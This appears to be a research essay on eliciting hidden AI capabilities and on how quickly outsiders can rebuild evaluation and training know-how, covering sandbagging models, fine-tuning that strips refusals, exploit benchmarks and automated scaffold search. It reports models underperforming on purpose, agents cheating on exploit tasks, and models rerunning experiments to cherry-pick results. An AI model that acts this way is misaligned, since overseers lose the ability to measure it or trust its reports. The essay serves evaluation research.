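*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering, which need fewer resources. It tested password-locked models and a tougher variant based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both, but steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the tougher models' hidden ability. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

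The verdict on steering now looks too strong. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured how a model's internal activity differs between honest answers and deliberately poor ones. They then set the activity to its honest level instead of pushing it in that direction. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, and two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the difference. It also worked for code on three models specialised in programming, but it failed on circuit-broken models. For the password-locked models, they recorded the honest answers with the password in the prompt, so an outsider without the password would first have to get honest behaviour some other way, for instance from a few correct examples.

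Fine-tuning on few examples can also go wrong. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, found that results varied widely from run to run. On one password-locked model, full fine-tuning reached 28% accuracy and LoRA 39%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 58%. All their tests were multiple choice, the format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples, so the two studies are compatible.

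*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in a contest between two teams from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team trained five models, some of which hid abilities, and the other tried to identify which ones did. The second team trained a suspect model on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task. This fully restored the hidden performance wherever the team tried it, and later analysis showed that it would also have worked on the one model hiding abilities that the team had missed.

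Fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, which made it look as if it had been hiding some of its ability. The missed model gained about 35 points on hacking exercises, although its password raised its score by only 13. Nobody can say how much of the extra gain came from ability the model already had and how much from learning. The clearest case of teaching is noughts and crosses, where the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

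An evaluator who elicits an ability this way has little to keep secret. Greenblatt and colleagues published their code, and any competent team with the weights can train on a handful of examples. Only a good demonstration is worth protecting. If an expert can write one in a day, or a stronger model can produce one for a few cents, secrecy probably gives a lead of days or weeks. The lead could be much longer for an ability that nobody else can demonstrate, because outsiders would have to use reinforcement learning instead.

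### OpenAI's attempt to teach

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model or filter its users' requests, so testing only the released version would miss how people might modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes the test, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch.

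The researchers simulated this adversary using OpenAI's best training methods. They made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused dangerous requests, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold.

The fine-tuned models stayed below o3 overall. In biology they improved substantially, mostly because they stopped refusing and made better use of web searches. They were usually level with or slightly ahead of the best other open-weight models. In hacking, training produced a small gain that could have been due to chance, and no other method the researchers tried added more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level exercises. It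 failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues tried to teach gpt-oss new abilities, but most of their gains look like elicitation of abilities it already had. The model may have had so much general training that specialised training could add little, or the training data may have been inadequate. They say that data for frontier abilities needs careful curation by experts, and that theirs was fairly small and had gaps. They also used simple scaffolds. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison and so makes their conclusion somewhat more reliable.

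OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, and outsiders cannot easily check the result. The claim that fine-tuning adds little is only as strong as OpenAI's effort to make it add more, so to confirm it an outside group would have to try as hard and also find little gain. Wallace and colleagues described the training only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private. The finding is also weak evidence about today's open-weight models, which are far more capable.

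*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this kind of worst-case fine-tuning test as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

### When the knowledge is missing

Research on safeguards gives a rough measure of how much harder it is to teach a model something new than to elicit what it already knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which developers filtered hazardous biology out of the text used in a model's main training run (pretraining). The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added afterwards. The best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge, which fine-tuning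 can uncover, whereas the filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

Partial filtering does much less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, and the model's biology scores were about what one would expect without that step.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. Most of the model's hacking ability therefore seems to have come from general training in programming and agent work. When an ability comes from general skills, a secret specialised recipe is worth less, because the next general model may acquire much of the ability without it.

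### What remains scarce

Since the techniques are public, the difficulty of rediscovering a teaching recipe depends on who can get the ingredients.

| Ingredient | Who has it | What others can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-made data | developers and government bodies that can pay specialists | answers from a stronger model, if one exists |
| Training environments with reliable scoring | large developers in many fields, anyone in software engineering | public task collections, which often need repair |
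| Full access to the weights | everyone for open-weight models, only the developer for closed ones | the developer's fine-tuning service, if it offers one |
| Compute | large companies and states for long training runs | small runs for a few thousand dollars |

Fine-tuning services blur the line between open and closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards from both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. But the developer decides what customers, including evaluators, can do with such a service, and can monitor their use.

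Reliable scoring is harder to get than it looks. Zhang and colleagues used two commercial AI models to audit SWE-Gym, a widely used public collection of SWE-bench-like tasks in which hidden tests decide the reward. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct repairs, for example because it relied on a private function that the task description never mentioned. Of the tasks in one training sample that the model never solved, 74% had such a test. For one of these tasks, adding a single sentence to the description raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts.

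The tests also accepted wrong repairs, which made up about a quarter of those that passed. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than training on the originals, while dropping the unsolved tasks gave no such gain. Zhang and colleagues have published their 1,087 audited tasks, so nobody has to repeat that work. An outsider in another field would have to do a similar audit, or might mistake a broken test for a lack of ability.

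Developers probably have a larger advantage in the range of their environments. The Kimi announcement of K3.1 Pro describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and a shared system for checking the quality of environments. Government bodies own some environments too. AISI has a set of scored hacking tasks at four difficulty levels, along with simulated networks to attack. It uses them for testing, but anyone who obtained them could also train on them.

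### What outside groups have matched

Outsiders have made the most progress in software engineering, where programs can check the answers. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) calls the amount of data and the availability of environments "first-class bottlenecks" for research on coding agents, but public supplies are growing quickly. SWE-Gym had 2,438 tasks. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes 45,320 environments, built on a cluster of 64 machines, and all the infrastructure is public. Two models trained on about 10,000 of the best environments solved 62.4% and 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and results were still improving as more data was added.

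A much smaller team did nearly as well at little cost. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent built by one researcher and two engineers, with two advisers, on 32 graphics processors at the Allen Institute for AI. They trained the agent to imitate a stronger model because reinforcement learning needed more infrastructure than they could manage.

The stronger model received a vague request to improve a randomly chosen function in a program, made a change, and wrote a description of it. It then tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. The team scored the match by the overlap between the two versions:

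r = (lines of the first change that reappear in the second) / (lines of the first change)

If the first change has 20 lines and the second attempt reproduces 12 of them, r is 0.6. The method needs no tests, so it works on any program. For about $2,000, the team trained what was then the best coding agent with public data, method and code. For $9,000, they matched Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight model. They estimate that reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much to reach the same performance.

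SERA solved up to 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, about as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, solved in a bare scaffold. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differed, but it suggests that a tiny team was about a year behind a leading developer on this kind of work.

Shen and colleagues found that strict checking of the training data hardly mattered at the scale they tested, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The difference in method probably explains this. A model can still learn how to read a program and make a change from an imperfect repair, but in reinforcement learning it learns only from the reward, so a wrong reward reinforces the wrong behavior.

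Shen and colleagues write, however, that a student model can rarely do much better than the teacher it copies, except on a single codebase that it has studied closely. Copying also doesn't always help. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful hacking transcripts from a precursor of o3, the model did not improve.

An outsider who can query a stronger model can train on its answers and approach its performance without learning its recipe. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy and may have to rely on reinforcement learning, which makes its environments and scoring the most valuable part of its know-how. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro shows that a well-funded rival can build such a system too. By the company's figures, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

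## Task sets built by experts

Task sets, like reinforcement learning, need good environments and reliable scoring. They usually also need a measure of how well people do on the tasks. Outsiders can build a comparable set within weeks or months if the problems come from public records and a program can check the answers. They need far longer if experts have to write the answers or spend days attempting the tasks.

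### From a threat to a finished task

Experts building a task set start with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes simulated networks in which the attacker already has a foothold inside a small company. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) assume an attacker who learns about a browser flaw from its published fix. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each choice limits what a score can show. For instance, a score on AISI's networks can't show whether a model could break in from outside.

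*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the task set METR used to estimate its time horizons. Each longer task consists of instructions, starting files such as code or data, and a scoring program. The set also includes tasks that take people only seconds. METR wrote 71 of these without running any model on them, to avoid bias, and then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

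Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) took the problems in *ExploitGym* from public bug records instead. The benchmark tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. They found 403 candidate flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and kept the 185 that passed their checks. Flaws in the Linux kernel and in ordinary programs brought the total to 898.

Each task also needs a working environment. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild old versions of many programs and repair the builds that failed. Lee and Brumley kept every component at a set version, because updating one may change how a flaw in another behaves. They wrote a script that takes a bug's identifier and prepares an environment of about 80 gigabytes.

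In hacking tasks, a program can check the result, so the builders don't need to know the solution. Google offers $10,000 for the first working attack on each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. At that price, human solutions for all 41 would cost $410,000, but the scoring program makes them unnecessary.

No program can check most answers in virology. Experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't require images. A reviewer who answers such a question unaided will usually disagree with the answer key even when the key is right, so a useful review has to check the reasoning behind each answer. Confirming the answers in a laboratory would take more time and money.

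Finished sets still contain mistakes. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once the standard test of general knowledge, have errors, so models can't honestly score much above 93%. In January 2026 METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed another 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. METR had been publishing results from this set for ten months.

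Cheating is hard to rule out because a correct result doesn't prove that the model solved the intended problem. In ExploitGym, Mythos retrieved the hidden string on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it didn't use the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues used two AI judges to detect such cases. To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. One judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. In ExploitBench, agents submitted 429 attempts that relied on a value they had guessed or seen once. The scoring program changes these values every round, so the attempts earned no credit.

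### Human baselines and their cost

A score of 40% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are for people. To measure this difficulty, METR had software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt its tasks. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. It collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

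Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. METR's payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they could earn more. METR therefore used only the successful attempts to estimate each task's length, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. For 21 tasks it had to rely on its researchers' estimates.

METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Timothy Lee. At that rate, 2,529 hours cost about $126,000 before bonuses, recruitment and staff time. The cost of timing people on one new task is roughly

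cost = w × t × n / s

where w is the hourly pay, t is the length of the task in hours, n is the number of successful attempts wanted and s is the share of attempts that succeed. For a 160-hour task, at $50 an hour, three successes and a success rate of one half cost $48,000. The cost would be lower if the people who failed gave up early.

Other builders spent their money and effort on different things. The security company SpecterOps designed and built AISI's simulated networks, according to an AISI statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* page. OpenAI adapted 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a public set about faulty laboratory procedures, and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Lee and Brumley timed no human experts, but running nine models on their 41 tasks cost about $108,000 at the average prices they report, with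 more than half of that spent on Mythos.

| Task set | Size | Human work | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 set | 170 tasks, from seconds to 30 hours | over 800 attempts, 2,529 hours | about $126,000 at minimum pay | Kwa and colleagues, Lee |
| The Last Ones, a simulated network | 32 steps, about 20 machines | outside specialists built it; an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it | not stated | AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* |
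| Virology Capabilities Test | 279 questions | experts wrote, reviewed and attempted the questions | not stated | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA | 108 questions | 19 scientists attempted them | not stated | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | two authors, about 4,900 lines of code | about $108,000 for 2,337 runs | Lee and Brumley |

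### Why evaluators keep tasks secret

A set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring is also a set of reinforcement-learning environments. Lee and Brumley write that developers increasingly use capability benchmarks to provide rewards in training. Brumley is chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, which offers AI developers environments, scoring programs and reward structures for teaching models security skills.

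ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 stages and scores each one, so that researchers can see where a model gets stuck. The stage scores would also make it better training material than a benchmark that scores only completed attacks. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning when every attempt fails, but it could earn rewards for these stages long before it completed an attack.

Lee and Brumley nevertheless published all their code and environments. The flaws were already public and the software makers had fixed them, so publication mainly saves others the engineering work. Publishing a task set is more dangerous when it contains knowledge outsiders can't easily get elsewhere.

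Secrecy around harmless tasks, such as METR's task of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, is meant to prevent contamination. METR shares only a small subset of its longer tasks, on request, so that AI systems aren't trained on them by accident or on purpose.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose a model would solve a share p of the tasks honestly, and that a share c has leaked into its training data, so that it solves all of those. Its score becomes

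c + (1 − c) × p

If p is 30% and c is 20%, the model scores 44%. The distortion also tends to grow, because newer models train on more recent text and are more likely to have seen the tasks. Evaluators could then mistake the spread of the answers for progress in ability.

Keeping a task set secret makes it harder to use and to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that before testing an open-weight model, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data. Outsiders can't check the set for broken tasks.

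Builders can partly avoid contamination without keeping tasks secret. In 2026 Anthropic updated SCONE-bench, its test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), to use only attacks reported after 1 January, the latest date in any tested model's training data. This left just 12 tasks, and the next generation of models may be trained on reports of all of them. Many of the flaws in ExploitGym have no published attack for a model to memorise, but this also means that some of its tasks may be impossible.

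### What a substitute has to match

An outsider who wants to know what a model can do can use a substitute for AISI's networks or METR's tasks, as long as it leads to the same conclusion. The scores don't have to match, because two equally good task sets will rarely give exactly the same score.

Take the invented team that solved 60% of 100 sealed networks. If an outsider built 100 networks of the same kind and difficulty, chance would make the two scores differ by up to about 14 points in 95% of cases, because

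1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.14

An outsider who measured 50% would therefore have no reason to think the substitute was worse. With 400 tasks in each set, the margin of error falls to about 7 points.

The harder problem is knowing whether the new tasks match the secret ones in kind and difficulty. Published scores can help with this. If an evaluator has released scores for ten models on the secret set, an outsider can run the same ten on the new tasks and check whether they rank in much the same order, with similar gaps.

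Outsiders can also get tasks without inventing them. They can collect problems from public records, as Wang and colleagues did, or make an existing public test harder, as OpenAI did when it asked for short written answers to ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions. Those with a budget can buy tasks. SpecterOps, which built AISI's simulated networks, sells dozens of ready-made ones and builds others to order.

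Criminals need a task set even less, because they can see whether an attack works by trying it on the real target. Attackers would use a task set mainly to tune a scaffold or fine-tune a model, and a rough one may be enough for that. Keeping a task set secret therefore protects the accuracy of the evaluator's measurements far better than it prevents others from gaining the ability being tested.

### The exploit benchmarks of spring 2026

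Anthropic's problem with measuring Mythos is a partial test of how fast substitutes appear. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that no public benchmark for building attacks was hard enough for Mythos when Anthropic announced it. ExploitGym and ExploitBench were public by mid-May, about five weeks after the announcement. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed on 26 May with a benchmark for finding flaws that is meant to avoid the hints in earlier tests.

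Another group that had finished an equally good private set on the day of the announcement would have had a lead of about five weeks. Building such a set from nothing would take longer. Wang and other members of the ExploitGym team had previously built CyberGym, a set of 1,507 reproducible flaws, and took many of their tasks from it. Lee and Brumley drew on Google's programme that rewards attacks on its browser engine. Both teams may well have begun before April.

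The teams weren't fully independent of the developers either. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, although the academic authors designed the benchmark. Anthropic also ran the Mythos tests for both benchmarks. More importantly, Anthropic had no secret benchmark for outsiders to match. The episode shows that outsiders could quickly supply a test the developer lacked, but not how closely they could match a hidden one.

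The two benchmarks also differ on how far ahead Mythos was. In ExploitBench's main set-up, Mythos ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 did so on none. In ExploitGym, Mythos solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Someone could therefore conclude that a model already on sale was nearly as capable as Mythos, or that nothing on sale came close, depending on which benchmark they relied on.

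Much of the difference probably comes from the software's defences. ExploitBench left the standard ones on, while ExploitGym had them off for its main results. Wang and colleagues then repeated the tasks each model had solved, this time with the defences on. Mythos still solved 45 of its 157, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. On the browser engine, which is also ExploitBench's target, Mythos solved 17 and GPT-5.5 solved 3. The two benchmarks' results are much closer when the conditions and targets are similar.

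Both benchmarks give the agent the flaw and test only whether it can produce the attack, so neither covers everything Anthropic had shown. An outsider would have to combine several substitutes to test the whole claim.

### What takes longest to replace

Human baselines are slow to replace because there is no public record of how long an expert needs for a new task. ExploitGym and ExploitBench compare models with one another, so they can show which model is better but not how many hours of a professional's work a model could do. More money can hire more people to work on separate tasks at once, but a 160-hour task still takes one person four weeks of full-time work. Timothy Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for such work, because many would have to leave their jobs.

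A second set of human baselines might also differ from the first. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some tasks from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The baseline also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. On OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus scored 54%. An outsider who used the original tasks with different experts could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model.

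Expert-checked answer keys are hard to replace when a program can't check the answers. OpenAI has far more money than most evaluators, yet its virology troubleshooting test uses 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Few people can write such questions, and those same people have to check them, usually alongside other work. A stronger AI model could draft questions, but experts would still have to confirm the answers.

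Even evaluators who keep their task sets secret have few long tasks. When METR expanded its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. AISI has six hacking tasks of that length and few human timings for them. So an outsider who can't produce good long tasks is less far behind these evaluators than one might assume from their secrecy.

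Very long tasks are also hard to design. METR (2026) notes that most months-long human projects require people to work together, whereas all its own tasks are self-contained. The task set must also have very few faulty tasks. If mistakes make 2% of the tasks impossible, no model can score above 98%, and METR's method would estimate that the length of task a model completes 99% of the time is zero for every model.

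### How soon models use up a task set

A task set stops being useful for comparing models once they solve nearly all of it. METR's method shows why this happens before a model reaches 100%. It estimates the chance that a model completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would complete 60% of 8-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 24 hours would complete 75%. On six such tasks, that is an average of 3.6 successes against 4.5. Doubling the horizon changes the result by less than one task.

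Timothy Lee reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR had enlarged the task set only in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the larger set nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

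AISI's tasks did not stay hard for much longer. Mythos completed the six longest on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A later version of Mythos became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. AISI is now building new networks and adding active defenders.

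Public sets have fared no better. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, then less than four months old, according to Eatransform's *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (2026), a post on a Japanese technology site. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of advanced mathematics problems.

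These lifetimes limit the lead an evaluator can gain from secrecy. If an evaluator spends six months building a private set and models solve all of it four months later, the set gives a lead of at most four months, even if no outsider ever builds a substitute. Secrecy slows contamination, but it doesn't stop models from getting better at the skill.

ExploitGym has lasted longer. OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on it in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). Nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 898 tasks are possible, so the model may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

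## Whether AI systems can rediscover the know-how themselves

Strong AI models can write and improve agent scaffolds with little human help, so outsiders no longer have to rediscover everything by hand. Several groups measured how well models do this in 2026. Models have been much worse at inventing new training methods. The difference seems to depend mostly on how easily a model can check whether its latest idea worked.

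### How a model searches for a scaffold

Automated scaffold search usually involves two models. The target model has to solve the tasks, and its weights stay fixed. The builder, often a stronger model working in a coding agent, writes a scaffold for the target and then repeats a loop:

1. It runs the target in the scaffold on a small set of validation tasks with known answers.
2. It reads the records of the failed attempts and looks for a cause.
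3. It revises the scaffold and runs the tasks again.

When the search ends, the researchers take the version that did best and test it, ideally on tasks the builder has never seen.

In one example from *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The scaffold let the model search a collection of articles twice. The original version repeated the question in the second search, and the model never reached the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The builder's version used the second search to look up the name found in the first. With that version, the model reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

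Builders also need a record of what they have tried. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), the builder gets summaries of earlier changes and their effects so that it doesn't repeat failed fixes. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the builder search the code, scores and full records of all earlier scaffolds. On a text-classification test, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the builder could read the full records and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores barely helped. Anyone who can run the target on suitable tasks can collect such records, so this part of the know-how is hard to keep secret.

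### Strong models building for weaker ones

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran 72 searches on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character in a story knows, believes or wants. A typical question depends on whether somebody saw an object being moved. The four benchmarks had 3,900 questions, and each builder got a sample of 195 with answers. The target was GPT-5.4-mini in 57 of the searches and Gemini-3.5-flash in the other 15.

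| Set-up | Average accuracy on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no scaffold | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a stronger model, no scaffold | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in scaffolds it built for itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 runs | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best run | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in a scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

All 57 scaffolds beat the bare model. The rise from 0.49 to 0.91 in the paper's abstract comes from the best run, and the average gain was a little under two thirds as large. The human-designed scaffold scored higher than every automated one.

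The most common techniques were simple, and most competent outsiders would think of them within a day. All 57 scaffolds forced the target's answers into a format the scoring software could read. Nearly all reduced the randomness of the target's output and used a separate procedure for each benchmark, and 45 made it reason step by step.

Nearly every scaffold used the simple techniques, so those techniques can't explain why some scaffolds did much better than others. The best scaffolds often replaced the target's reasoning with ordinary code. Across the runs that recorded how each answer was produced, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code answered by itself (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote rules that answered practically every question and scored 87.9%.

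That run provides almost no evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do, since the model did so little of the work. It does show that Opus could work out the regularities of the test. An evaluator who uses automated search to measure a target model's abilities therefore has to check how much of the work the target did. An attacker wouldn't care which model did the work, but rules that fit one benchmark's question templates are unlikely to work elsewhere.

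Builders used the validation questions about five times on average, and those that used them more did hardly any better. Thinking longer helped more, with Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaging 71.1% at its lowest reasoning effort and 85.6% at its highest. Stronger target models gained less from scaffolds. Scaffolds from the same five builders raised Gemini-3.5-flash's average from 76.1% to 87.1%, but in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark it did worse than with no scaffold.

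### More successes or new abilities?

Lee and colleagues also tried a harder problem, TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks for an agent. The builder, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, started from two strong public scaffolds. A typical search covered about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and took a few hours, whereas METR spent weeks tuning its own scaffolds.

When Opus 4.6 was also the target, the resulting scaffold scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the better of the two starting points, a difference of about one and a half tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They call this standard practice on the benchmark and checked for signs that the scaffold had memorised particular tasks. But research cited in *SoL-Pi* (2026) found limited gains on unseen tasks and warned that such overlap can exaggerate improvements. Another automated search,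 cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on the same benchmark.

One hand-built scaffold, ForgeCode, stayed well ahead at 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its score from its public code and suspect the score depends on unpublished components. If they are right, a few hours of search matched nearly all the public know-how but not one company's unpublished work.

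Other teams can easily reuse the search method itself. *HERO* (2026), by another team, reused the published Meta-Harness code with GPT-5 as the builder, and needed 50 or 100 example tasks per benchmark and 4 to 11 rounds.

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness to test whether an optimised scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or only solve the same tasks more often. On 100 legal cases where the model had to predict the criminal charges, the scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's first-attempt score by 25 points. It then scored 16 points higher than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did with the original scaffold. When each model got 64 attempts per case and any success counted, the larger model led by 60% to 56%.

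The original scaffold solved 53 of the cases at least once in 64 attempts. The new one solved 49 of these and 7 others. Most of its gain came from succeeding more often on cases the original could already solve. Where answers are easy to check, an outsider could get much the same benefit by running more attempts with the old scaffold.

The optimised scaffold helped little on hard questions. Kim and colleagues repeated the search on HotpotQA, the question set that includes *Blow Out*, with more hard questions among the validation tasks. The share of hard questions solved on the first attempt was 59.3%, up from 56.9% after the first search. The share solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%, compared with 78.0% for a model four times the size.

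Scaffolds can add more when they control what the model sees, as in the *Blow Out* case. On AppWorld's hard tasks, where an agent operates simulated phone and web apps, the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 82.5% to about 90%. Many evaluations of dangerous abilities involve this kind of interaction, so automated search may reveal more in them than it did on the legal cases.

The scaffolds also transferred poorly. Kim and colleagues tried the scaffold that had worked on the legal cases on three new classification tasks, and with 64 attempts it did worse than the original on all three. Its code chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. On a set of banking questions, that rule picked a prompt that allowed several answers, although each question had exactly one. An outsider with a stolen scaffold might have a similar problem, though the faulty rule is visible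 in the code.

### Inventing a training method

Scaffold search mostly recombines known techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a new one. Epoch AI measured the models against a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model using only a score for each attempt. The new method also uses written feedback, such as an error message, to teach the model why an attempt failed.

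Epoch AI chose the method because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each model was asked to beat a strong existing baseline with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The models had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the two were compared after similar training times. The figure is 35% on a generous reading, according to the summary by Owen and Bye (2026), but Sol's method made training much slower. Its small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

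Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and reported the better results, which makes a useless method look good. If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People had to check all the results, which uses up some of the labour the models were meant to save.

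Newer models released before Epoch AI finished its write-up scored better. However, their training data probably included the paper, and they showed signs of having memorised it, so their scores are much weaker evidence of whether they can invent a method. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results.

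These runs are a better test of whether a model can carry out a method it already knows, and none of them fully matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So an outsider who relies on AI to implement a leaked or published training recipe may not get its full benefit right away.

### Where the same model did far better

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a task with much quicker feedback. The company gave each model a script that trains a small language model and asked it to reach a fixed quality in as few training steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and people had got it down to 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closes

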